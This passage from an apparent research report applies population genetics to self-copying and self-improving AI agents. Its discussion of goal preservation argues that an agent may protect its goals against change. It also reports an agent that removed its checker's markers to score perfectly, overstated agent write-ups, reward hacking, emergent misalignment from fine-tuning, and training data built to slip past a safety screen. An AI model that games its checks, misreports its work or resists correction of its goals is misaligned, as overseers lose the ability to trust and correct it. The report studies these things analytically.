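| 2 | Slightly wider network, longer training | 18.5 | 12 of 21 |
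| 3 | Learning rate 2.5 times as high | 14.5 | 21 of 25 |

The first mutation made training more expensive and left its carrier with fewer offspring, but it spread because far more of those offspring worked. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations. The population had nearly died out earlier, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose parents by how little they trained, without counting their working offspring. A mutant that hardly trained supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Selection therefore improves copying only if it favors agents that leave more working descendants. An operator who rewards agents for starting many copies quickly could make copying worse.

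Copying also became more accurate in the 2024 experiment in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, which showed signs of survival of the flattest. Each network inherited 100 bits that described its structure and training. It then had to learn to copy such bits and to recognize handwritten digits, and an inherited setting divided the training effort between the two. In a population of 1,000 networks, errors per copy fell from as many as 7 to 0.04 over 6,000 generations.

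Copying and recognition competed for the same network, so improving one could worsen the other. Some later antimutators cut the error rate by 1.8 to 13 percent but lost 0.01 to 0.07 percent in recognition accuracy. One mutator moved a layer of the network from copying to recognition. Accuracy rose from 93 to 96 percent, but errors rose from below 0.02 to 5.5 per copy, and only 6 percent of the offspring worked. One of these offspring happened to undo the change and carried three new mutations, which later spread through the whole population. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) mentions a similar trade-off between copying and other tasks in earlier self-replicating networks.

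The 2024 networks also made 2.3 times as many copying errors when the researchers showed them random images instead of digits. A file-copying program doesn't have this weakness, because it works the same way whatever task the agent is doing.

### Replicators that mutated their own weights

In Hintze's other population experiment, offspring inherited their parent's weights directly, without training. The ancestor had 10,761 weights. A model's weights produced a text containing a program that copied the weights, changed some at random and saved the result as the child. The text also contained a controller for the block-catching game described earlier, and the controller's score determined how many children the model had. Each additional success out of 80 trials raised its fitness by 20 percent.

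Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The expected number of changed weights per copy is the number of weights times the chance that each one changes.

| Chance that a weight changes | Changed weights per copy | Copies that differ from the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 | 66% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 28% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
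| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 3% |

At every mutation rate, the working models improved on the ancestor's score of 50 percent, then stalled at an average of 57 to 60 percent. No population came close to a perfect score, which Hintze's single lineage had reached in 107 steps when only its controller varied. The share of working models also fell, faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out in a mutational meltdown. The program took up 1,430 of the 2,030 characters in the text, so most mutations that altered the text damaged the model's ability to reproduce.

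Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In nearly every working model from these populations, two new characters in the line of code that should have changed the weights turned the rest of that line into a comment, which the computer ignores. The program still copied the weights but no longer altered them. For 20 generations, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent, and Hintze describes these populations as frozen.

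The advantage of freezing follows from the formula for antimutators. If, for illustration, one in ten changes stopped a model from working, a mutating model with 1.08 changes per copy would lose about 10 percent of its children. A frozen model would lose none, so it would leave 11 percent more working children. While frozen models were rare, that advantage would double their share in about seven generations. This required no foresight, since a random mutation switched off further mutations and selection then spread the frozen models.

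Hintze then tried to prevent freezing by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero. This made mutation compulsory but didn't make mutations any more useful, and all 80 additional populations, 20 at each mutation rate, died out. At the lowest rate, only about 3 copies in 100 differed from their parents, so the rule eliminated nearly all of them. At the highest rate, about two-thirds differed, but the rule removed the copies that had gained no new damage. In terms of Muller's ratchet, it destroyed the best class in every generation.

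The same problem would arise if an overseer tried to keep AI agents adaptable by requiring them to vary. An agent could comply by changing an irrelevant character in a text file each time it copied itself, which would make the copies different without improving any of them. To require useful variation, the overseer would have to test what the changes do.

### Preserving goals through exact copies

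An agent that plans ahead could choose exact copying to protect its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an agent with goals will usually try to protect them, because a future version with different goals would pursue those instead. In one of his examples, an agent that loves books would not want to be altered to enjoy burning them. The same argument applies to copies. If an agent expects a copy to act on its behalf, a copying error that changes the copy's goals is a loss by the agent's own standards, even if the altered copy reproduces faster.

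Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve detailed values for millions of years or longer, partly through digital error correction. A simple method is to store three copies of a file and regularly restore any bit that differs from the other two. If each bit has a chance e of changing between repairs, the chance that at least two copies are wrong is about 3e². If e is 10⁻¹⁵ and repairs are made once a year, a file of 8 × 10¹² bits would gain a wrong bit about once every 4 × 10¹⁶ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe.

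This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A fire, a software fault or an intruder could damage all three at once, so they would have to be kept in different places and under separate control. Even if the file stays exact, the agent's behaviour may change. It may meet situations that its goals never covered, or record new aims in its memory while its weights stay the same.

The LessWrong essay *nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* argues that replicators tend to keep mutating even when near-perfect copying is possible, mainly because their parts have partly conflicting interests. It also predicts that even a tiny mutation rate will rise over time towards a stable optimum. Mutation rates mostly fell in the experiments by Hintze and by Clune and colleagues, which counts against this prediction as a general rule. A commenter objected that error-correcting codes make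 exact copying easy for computers, and the essay's author agreed that a mutation rate of zero would remove the pressure to change.

The essay argues more convincingly that when agents depend on one another, each benefits if the others are willing to revise their goals, because this makes agreement easier. An agent might therefore accept some change to its own goals in exchange for cooperation, at least while no agent is powerful enough to impose its goals on the rest. Omohundro also allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to make a threat credible, or discard part of them if storing that part took too many resources.

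An agent may also need to change its weights to learn something. Omohundro's argument gives it a reason to keep its goals but not its present skills. Neural networks don't store goals and skills in separate places, so fine-tuning for a new skill can also alter goals. The agent would have to weigh the value of the skill against that risk, and could keep an exact copy of its old self for comparison. Some agents may have no lasting goals to protect, and developers can train models to accept correction.

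The case for deliberate preservation is therefore strongest for an agent that has stable goals, understands that its copies will act on those goals, and controls how the copies are made. Selection can favour exact copying even when none of these conditions is met, as the frozen populations show.

### Carrying the results over to large models

The language models in Hintze's evolution experiments had between about ten thousand and a million weights, and the 2024 networks had at most two million. Models with a trillion weights are about a million times larger. The finding that carries over best to models of that size is the direction of selection, toward fewer copying errors, because the argument for antimutators depends on the number of harmful errors and not on the size of the replicator. Evidence from viruses, bacteria, digital organisms and two kinds of neural network also supports it.

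The speed of change in Hintze's experiment does not apply to large models. Hintze reports one population that improved from 5.5 to 92 percent, and its ancestor was built to leave room for improvement. A single mutation could transform its copying because one line of its genome affected the whole training process. Large models normally copy their weights with ordinary file commands, so they can start with the exact copying that twelve of Hintze's populations evolved.

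We can also infer little from the meltdowns about how long a large model would last under random changes. In the small replicators, the weights had to reproduce the copying program character by character, and most of the text they produced was code that a single wrong character could break. A large model's copying program is a separate file, so random changes to the weights would leave it intact. The tests of flipped bits described earlier suggest that most such changes would also do little harm to the model.

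The stalled scores of 57 to 60 percent do not set a limit for large models either, because Hintze's program changed weights without any information about which changes would improve the controller. The experiments support Hintze's view that self-copying models are unlikely to evolve through random changes to their weights. Hintze did not test models that choose their changes, as a large model can by copying its weights exactly and then fine-tuning the copy on selected material.

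## Tracing how AI agents change themselves and how well the changes are aimed

An agent that fine-tunes itself on chosen material violates the assumption that a mutation's usefulness does not affect its chance of arising. Judging how far the standard results go wrong for such agents requires knowing how well the assumption holds for organisms and how often an agent's changes to itself help.

### The fluctuation test

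A virus that attacks a culture of bacteria usually kills nearly all of them, but a few resistant cells often survive and multiply. In the early 1940s, biologists disagreed about whether contact with the virus produced this resistance or chance mutations had produced it before the virus arrived. Examining the survivors could not show which explanation was right, because they and their offspring are resistant either way.

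In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, the biologists Luria and Delbrück (1943) settled whether the virus causes resistance or the resistance comes from earlier mutations. They grew many separate cultures, each from at most 500 sensitive *E. coli*, spread each culture on a plate full of virus and counted the resistant colonies. If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, so similar cultures should have similar counts, with a variance equal to the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the count depends on when they happened. A mutation eight divisions before the virus arrives leaves 256 resistant descendants, while one that happens just before leaves a single resistant cell. Most cultures should then have few survivors, and an occasional culture should have a great many.

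In an experiment with 87 cultures, the mean was 28.6 survivors and the variance 6,431.

| Resistant bacteria in a culture | Cultures observed | Cultures expected if the virus caused resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | practically none |
| 1 to 10 | 34 | practically none |
| 11 to 50 | 13 | 87 |
| 51 to 500 | 11 | practically none |

The counting method did not cause the spread, because ten samples from the same culture had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15. Luria and Delbrück also used the cultures without survivors to estimate the mutation rate. If cultures have m mutations on average, a share e^(−m) has none, so 29 out of 87 cultures without survivors gives an m of 1.10. With 240 million cells per culture, that comes to about three mutations per billion bacteria per division cycle.

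### The dispute over directed mutation

The virus kills sensitive bacteria so quickly that a cell needing hours to produce a helpful mutation would die first. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues tried a milder pressure by putting *E. coli* that could not digest lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. The cells starved without dying, and new colonies that could digest lactose kept appearing for days. Cairns and colleagues suggested that bacteria might have some way of choosing which mutations to make.

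Later experiments pointed to undirected mutation after all. *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) notes that starved cells also acquire many useless mutations. *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* describes two explanations, and in both, mutations arise whether or not they are useful. In one, starvation raises the mutation rate. In the other, the defective gene still works slightly, so cells that happen to have extra copies of it can grow a little, and each extra copy is another place where the repairing mutation can occur. *Evidence for Retromutagenesis as a Mechanism for Adaptive Mutation in Escherichia coli* reports continuing disagreement about how much slow growth and higher mutation rates each contribute.

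*What is mutation?* draws a stronger conclusion from the same research. It argues that regulated mutation may be the rule, from bacteria to humans, because the cell's own stress responses switch on the extra mutations. Such regulation would change U but not how well the mutations are aimed.

Some bacteria concentrate mutations where they are most often useful. *Haemophilus influenzae*, which can cause meningitis, has short repeated sequences in several genes that shape its surface. The enzyme that copies DNA easily slips on a repeat and adds or drops a unit, which switches the gene off or back on. In some genes this happens about once in 1,000 to 10,000 divisions, so a large population always includes cells that the host's immune system does not yet recognize. Richard Moxon and colleagues drew attention to these sites, called contingency loci, in 1994. Evolution has concentrated such mutations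 in the right genes, but each switch occurs whether or not the cell needs it.

CRISPR comes closer to directed variation. A bacterium that survives a virus can cut a piece of about 30 letters out of the virus's DNA and insert it into its own genome, where it helps the cell and its descendants recognize and destroy that virus. Explorer's Guide to Biology's *Mutations Relentless Drivers of Evolution and Disease* calls this an example of Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of acquired characteristics. The exception is narrow because the system stores only short pieces of genetic material. A cell also sometimes stores a piece of its own genome by mistake, which is often fatal.

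An AI agent can store almost any kind of lesson, so the fluctuation test should give the opposite result for agents. Suppose an analyst watches many separate groups of agents meet the same new problem and counts how many agents in each group end up with a saved solution. If the agents work out the solution after meeting the problem, similar groups should have similar counts. If a few groups have very high counts and most have none, a useful variant probably existed beforehand and had already multiplied. The test works only if agents cannot share solutions while it runs, because one lucky agent could otherwise spread its solution to its whole group.

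### Five ways for an agent to change itself

*RSI-Anything* (2026) lists earlier systems that improve their own code, memories, training environments or policies (the rules by which agents choose actions, usually stored in their weights). For a population geneticist, the useful way to classify these systems is by which files change, because that determines what later copies inherit.

| Change | What later copies inherit | Main cost | How to undo it in one agent | Usual test before use |
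|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or memory edit | A few kilobytes of text | One request to a model | Restore the old text | Often none |
| Scaffold rewrite | Program files | Testing the new version | Restore the old files | Software tests, benchmark tasks |
| New adapter | A small file of extra weights | Minutes to hours on one chip | Remove the adapter | Questions kept out of training |
| Full fine-tuning | A complete new weight file | Many chips for a large model | Reload the old weights, if somebody kept them | Questions kept out of training, safety tests |
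| Merging models | A mixture of several models' weights | Arithmetic on the files, without training | Reload the parents' files | Questions kept out of training |

Edits to prompts and memory are the quickest and easiest changes to make, and the least tested. Scaffold changes can be nearly as quick. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, so it can use a new tool before the tool has been tested on any benchmark.

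When Edward Hu and colleagues introduced the most widely used kind of adapter in 2021, they needed to store only 35 megabytes for each new version of a 350-gigabyte model. Full fine-tuning changes the whole file, and a common way of doing it takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a trillion-weight model would need 16 terabytes of memory, eight times the size of its 16-bit weight file.

Merging usually means averaging the weights of models that descend from the same ancestor. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues described a version that adds models to the average one at a time and keeps each one only if accuracy on separate test data does not fall. Merging resembles sex in that it combines changes from different lineages, but it blends them, whereas a child inherits each gene whole. If agents paired off at random and averaged their weights, the variance of any weight among their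 offspring would be half that among the parents. Population genetics results for sexual populations rely on particulate inheritance, which preserves variation through mating, so they do not carry over to averaged models.

The times in the table apply to a single agent. If the agent has copied itself, an operator has to find and restore each copy as well. Restoring an agent's files also does not reverse what the agent did before then.

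### How often scaffold rewrites help

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Practical systems cannot produce such proofs, so newer designs test each change instead. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one coding agent and kept an archive of its working descendants. In each round the system picked a parent from the archive, favouring high scorers with few working offspring. A language model read the records of the parent's failures and proposed one improvement. The parent then programmed that improvement into its own scaffold, while the language models stayed fixed.

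After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20 percent for the original. Every change was meant as an improvement, but only 51.3 percent of the new agents could still edit code. The others could not modify themselves again, so nearly half of the changes ended their line of descent. The run cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent.

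The best score fell to 23 percent in a control run that kept only the latest working agent, because one bad change held back every later agent. In a second control run, where the original agent made all the changes, the best score reached only 39 percent, and only 32.5 percent of the new agents could edit code. Agents that had improved at programming therefore also seem to have made better changes, although the comparison rests on one expensive run of each kind.

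The value of a scaffold change also depends on the agent's model. Zhang and colleagues developed another agent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, using OpenAI's o3-mini. Its new scaffold raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent with that model, but only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Biologists call this kind of dependence between genes epistasis. A change that helped one agent may not help another with different weights.

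Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted improvements more directly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the scaffold of a research agent built to improve other programs. Each rewrite starts from the best version so far and replaces it only if it gets a higher grade on data the agent cannot see. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. In two repeat runs, it accepted two and four.

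These counts are weak evidence, because noise alone would produce some acceptances. If 100 agents were equally good and received noisy grades one after another, the kth agent would have a 1/k chance of setting a new record. The expected number of records after the first grade is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

which is close to what the three runs achieved. Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in choosing the rewrites.

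| Benchmark | Original agent | After five accepted rewrites | After all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 |
| Research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.26 ± 0.21 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |

(Each benchmark has its own scale. The ranges are one standard error.)

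The seven rewrites together clearly helped, but the last two made a clear difference only in the programming contests. The final agent had also acquired a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. The rule always left the solutions in the same order, so it never changed a choice. In biological terms, it was a neutral mutation that spread along with useful ones. Another change repaired a scoring program that used to crash, so part of the rise in the agent's grade may come from better scoring.

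It is less clear whether agents get better at improving themselves. Srikanth and colleagues let an improved agent propose the rewrites in three runs and a human-designed agent in three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents could also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Procedures evolved for reviewing papers and designing robot rewards remained useful for grading mathematics, a task not used to develop them. This is evidence of better aim, but the researchers say it does not establish self-accelerating improvement.

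### Choosing what to train on

Agents that change their own weights have to choose what to train on. In the SEAL method described earlier, a model writes its own training examples and settings, which Zweiger and colleagues call a self-edit. They tested a model with one billion weights on eight visual puzzles that it had not practised on. It solved none of them without changing its weights. Its first self-edits led to a correct answer 20 percent of the time, and this rose to 72.5 percent after training that reinforced successful self-edits. The researchers had picked puzzles that a well-chosen self-edit could solve, so the success rate on arbitrary problems would be lower.

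Inventing a new training method is much harder. Epoch AI, a research group, gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to match a recent human method they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

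AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that, in evaluations from the past year, agents do best where a test quickly shows whether a change worked. In the essay's two case studies of research without such a test, agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A population of agents may therefore adapt well to demands it can measure and poorly to others.

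### Comparison with random mutations

Random mutations help less often than most of these deliberate changes. In 2004 Rafael Sanjuán and colleagues made 48 random single-letter changes in vesicular stomatitis virus, of which about 40 percent were lethal and 4 percent beneficial. In 2007 Lília Perfeito and colleagues estimated that one new mutation in 150 is beneficial in *E. coli*. Hintze found that in the simplest of his self-copying models, whose genome was almost entirely code, 17 of 60 offspring over three generations contained copying errors, and every error was lethal.

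| Kind of change | Share that disabled the replicator | Share that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes in vesicular stomatitis virus | 40% | 4% |
| Random mutations in *E. coli* | not estimated | about 0.7% |
| Copying errors in Hintze's simplest model | 100% | 0 |
| Rewrites in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 49% | not counted |
| Rewrites in AIDE², three runs | not counted | 7%, 2% and 4% |
| SEAL's self-edits, before and after practice | not counted | 20% and 72.5% |

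(For AIDE², "helped" means that the rewrite earned a better grade, and for SEAL that it led to a correct answer.)

The share for AIDE² looks no better than that for the virus, but a rewrite can change many lines of code at once, whereas Sanjuán and colleagues changed one letter. Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why the size of a change matters. If an organism is at distance d from the best possible combination of n traits, a random change of size r helps with a probability of about

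1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 traits and d = 1, a change of size 0.1 helps 31 percent of the time, one of size 0.4 about 2 percent and one of size 0.6 about 0.1 percent. Large random changes almost never help, so a success rate of a few percent for large rewrites is good evidence of aim.

Much of the aim comes from testing changes and rejecting the bad ones. AIDE² discarded at least 92 of 99 proposals, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept broken agents out of its archive. In the Price equation, this filtering belongs in the selection term if the analyst counts every tested version as an agent, and in the transmission term if only the versions that go into use count. The total change is the same either way, but the analyst has to use one definition throughout.

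### Two million models on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For many of these, the developers state which model they fine-tuned, so the researchers could draw family trees. They compared traits such as licences, languages and the wording of descriptions. Related models resembled each other, but siblings tended to be more alike than parent and child.

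This is the reverse of what rare, undirected mutation produces in asexual organisms, where siblings differ by two sets of mutations and a parent and child by only one. A short calculation shows what the reversal requires. Suppose that a trait changes in a share μ of all children, and that two changed siblings end up alike with probability c. A parent and child match with probability 1 − μ, and two siblings with probability (1 − μ)² + cμ². Siblings match more often only if

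μ > 1 / (1 + c)

If all changes go in the same direction (c = 1), the reversal requires more than half of the children to change. If only a quarter of changed pairs end up alike, it requires more than 80 percent to change. If changed siblings never match, the reversal is impossible. The finding therefore supports the researchers' description of these mutations as fast and directed. They also found common directions, such as from several languages to English only and from restrictive licences to permissive ones.

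The study is weaker evidence about agents that modify themselves, because people made most of these changes and the researchers compared labels and descriptions, not weights. Shared habits could explain some of the resemblance, since one developer may upload ten versions with the same template. Changes in a common direction are also not necessarily improvements. Many new licences, for instance, broke the terms of the parent's licence. Still, the study is good evidence against the assumption that changes in model families cancel out on average, which is the usual reason for setting the transmission term to zero.

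### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning for one purpose can change behaviour that seems unrelated. Geneticists call the corresponding effect in organisms, where one gene influences several traits, pleiotropy. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including some recommending that AI enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The same flawed code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The cause was apparently the intention implied by the examples, which a test of programming skill would not have detected.

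Fine-tuning can have side effects even when the training material is harmless. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 5.5 to about 32 percent. For a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the share rose from 0.3 to about 16 percent. Nobody has measured how often fine-tuning has side effects, but these results and the forgetting described earlier suggest that an analyst should expect some from any round of fine-tuning, unless tests of unrelated abilities show otherwise.

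Screening the training data offers only partial protection. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a safety screen. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. An agent without such instructions, picking training texts for some other purpose, would be less likely to produce harmful data, but it could not rule that out by reading the texts.

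Side effects can also be good. AIDE² selected agents only for their grades, but the agents also did less reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without doing the intended job better. Their rate of reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 percent on a separate set of 38 tests. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused the drop.

### Noisy tests and inflated reports

When a test is used to pick the best of many changes, the winner's score tends to exaggerate how good it is. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its development, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The original agent scored 14 percent on both, so the gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller. Small tests make the exaggeration worse because their scores vary more by chance. For an agent that solves 40 percent of tasks, the standard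 error is about 6 percentage points with 60 tasks and 3.5 with 200.

If a test measures the wrong thing, more testing does not correct the error. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model to show that more search in this case only brings agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers saw a small example when they set it to reduce how often it falsely claimed to have used tools. One variant earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone.

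An agent's own account of its changes is also unreliable. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. If such a model decided which of its changes to pass on, it would keep some that were useless or harmful, and its notes would mislead any later copy that relied on them.

The assumption that variation is blind to need therefore fails for an agent's deliberate changes, but these changes don't achieve their aim reliably enough to assume that the transmission term is positive. Whether it is positive or negative depends largely on what happens to a change between its proposal and the next copy. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had put every rewrite into use untested, half of its agents could not have made another rewrite.

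## Estimating how fast a population of AI agents adapts

Deliberate changes can be useful more often than random ones, but a population adapts only once many of its members have them. Population genetics has formulas for how often useful mutations arise, how many survive, how long they take to spread and how much they slow each other's spread. These formulas assume that a mutation spreads only when its carriers reproduce. An AI developer can send an improvement to every copy at once, so an analyst first has to find out how improvements spread in the population being studied.

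### The survival of a useful mutation

Most useful mutations disappear soon after they arise, because their first few carriers happen to leave no offspring. Ronald Fisher was the first to study this problem, in 1922. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains that he realized one can study a mutation's carriers separately from the rest of the population while the mutation is rare.

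Suppose that each carrier leaves 1 + s offspring on average, with the random variation of a Poisson distribution. Let π be the chance that a carrier's descendants survive in the long run. They die out only if the descendants of every one of its offspring die out, which gives

1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π)

For small s the solution is close to 2s, a rule that J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. A mutation with an s of 0.03 therefore has about a 6 percent chance of fixation, the biologists' word for spreading to the whole population. (The equation itself gives 5.8 percent.)

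In *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021) prove a more general form of the rule, 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. In the Poisson case ρ² is 1. If a few agents make most of the copies and ρ² is 10, the chance that an improvement spreads through the population falls from 6 to 0.6 percent. An operator who lets all agents make similar numbers of copies lowers the variance, so fewer improvements are lost by chance.

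Simulations of 250,000 individuals in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* confirm that the rule works only for small advantages, but improvements to agents can be large. If an agent reproduces twice as fast as the others, s is 1. The rule then gives an impossible 200 percent, while the equation gives 80 percent.

### The length of a sweep

Once a mutation has survived its first generations, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation. It has to rise from about 1/N to about N, which takes

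t ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

generations. Biologists call this spread a selective sweep. With an s of 0.03 and 100,000 members, it takes about 768 generations, as Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, calculates. Population size matters little, since 500,000 members need only 875 generations.

The formula somewhat overestimates how long a mutation takes to spread. A mutation that survives its early generations has usually reached about 1/s copies by luck, and it grows steadily only after that. Starting from that number, *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* estimates that a mutation becomes common after ln(Ns)/s generations and takes about twice as long to fix. In the example, these times are about 270 and 530 generations.

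*Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* describes such a sweep in a laboratory population of *E. coli*. None of 51 sampled clones had the mutation at generation 500, but 45 percent had it at generation 1,000 and 97 percent at generation 1,500. Between the last two samples, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grew by about 0.7 percent per generation.

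The fixation and sweep formulas hold for agents that spread only by copying themselves, as long as s is small. The calendar time a sweep takes depends on how often the agents copy themselves. At one generation a month, 768 generations take 64 years, and at one an hour they take 32 days.

### Competition between useful mutations

If each copy has U_b useful mutations on average, a population of N members produces N × U_b of them per generation. In Desai and Fisher's model, a mutation survives with a probability of s instead of 2s, because the number of offspring has a variance of 2. Each surviving mutation adds s to the average growth rate, so the growth rate rises per generation by

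v = N × U_b × s²

This formula holds only when useful mutations are rare enough that one sweep ends before the next begins, so N × U_b must be far below 1/ln(Ns). For s = 0.03 and N = 100,000, 1/ln(Ns) is about 0.12.

Above the limit, several useful mutations spread at the same time in different lineages. In an asexual population they cannot all take over, because no descendant can inherit mutations from two lineages. Biologists call this competition clonal interference. Mutations in the fittest lineages matter most, since nearly all the others eventually disappear with their carriers. Desai and Fisher find that the speed is then roughly

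v ≈ 2s² × ln(Ns) / [ln(s/U_b)]²

The table applies both formulas to populations with an s of 0.03 and a U_b of 10⁻⁵.

| Population size | Rise in growth rate per generation, ignoring competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0009% | about the same |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.022% |
| 10 million | 9% | 0.035% |
| 1 billion | 900% | 0.048% |

Above 100,000 members, making the population 10,000 times larger only about doubles its speed.

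*Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* reports how common this competition was in three evolution experiments. Of the mutations the researchers identified, 63 percent peaked and then declined, and more than half of those had disappeared by the end.

Sex reduces the waste by bringing useful mutations from different lineages together in one descendant, an advantage Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller proposed around 1930. But in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, Weissman and Barton (2012) consider an idealized population in which every individual draws each gene at random from a common pool. Even there, once useful mutations are very common, the rate of adaptation grows only with the logarithm of their supply. On real chromosomes, neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together, which strengthens the competition between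 mutations. The rate of adaptation then depends mainly on how often recombination separates neighbouring genes, and hardly on how many useful mutations arise.

If agents copy themselves exactly and never revise themselves, U_b is practically zero, and the formulas correctly predict that no new improvements arise.

### Sending an improvement to every copy

A developer who runs 100,000 copies of an agent can replace a file in all of them. An improved file then reaches the whole population however small its advantage, so neither the 2s rule nor the sweep formula holds. Yudkowsky similarly contrasts genes, which spread only through their carriers, with a programmer who posts code on the internet. *evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the natural selection of earlier life is no basis for guessing how fast artificial life would evolve, partly because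 code could cross the planet within seconds.

A large weight file takes longer to distribute than a short text file. At two gigabytes per second, sending a two-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes, so a single server that sent one copy at a time would need more than three years to supply 100,000 agents. If every updated agent instead passes the file to another agent in each round, the number of updated agents doubles each time, and 17 rounds reach all 100,000 in less than five hours. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the population size N, as the number of generations does in biological adaptation.

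It also returns when agents have no common operator but adopt useful files from one another. Suppose each agent without the improvement meets one random agent a day and, if that agent has the file, copies it half the time. The improvement then spreads along the same curve as a mutation, with an s of about 0.5 per day, and takes about 46 days to reach all 100,000 agents.

Testing a new version may take longer than distributing it. Suppose the current version completes 50 percent of its tasks and a new one completes 51.5 percent, a relative improvement of 3 percent. Each version has to attempt about 8,900 tasks before the difference equals two standard errors. If each task takes an hour and 1,000 run at once, the comparison takes about 18 hours. Natural selection sorts such variants without a test, but it takes hundreds of generations.

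Finding an improvement can be the slowest step. AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent, needed eight days of computing to find seven accepted rewrites. A much larger search can be faster. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that roughly 10,000 of its agents had produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The search took 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying the proof took another 17.

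For a population that shares every improvement, the counterpart of N × U_b × s² is the number of proposals tested per day times the share that help times the average gain. If the population tests twelve proposals a day and 5 percent of them improve performance by 3 percent each, performance rises by about 1.8 percent a day. The number of copies is not a factor in this product, so a larger population adapts faster only if its members do more searching or testing.

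Designers can also change several parts at once. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to carriers of gene A. If 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent, so B is very unlikely to become fixed before A has spread. A programmer can write both parts in an afternoon. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, another essay from 2007, argues that human designers supply most of the information in a complex product and that market selection adds only a few bits. By a similar count, a sweep that picks one variant out of 100,000 supplies about 17 bits, while a single rewrite of an agent's code can change thousands of bits.

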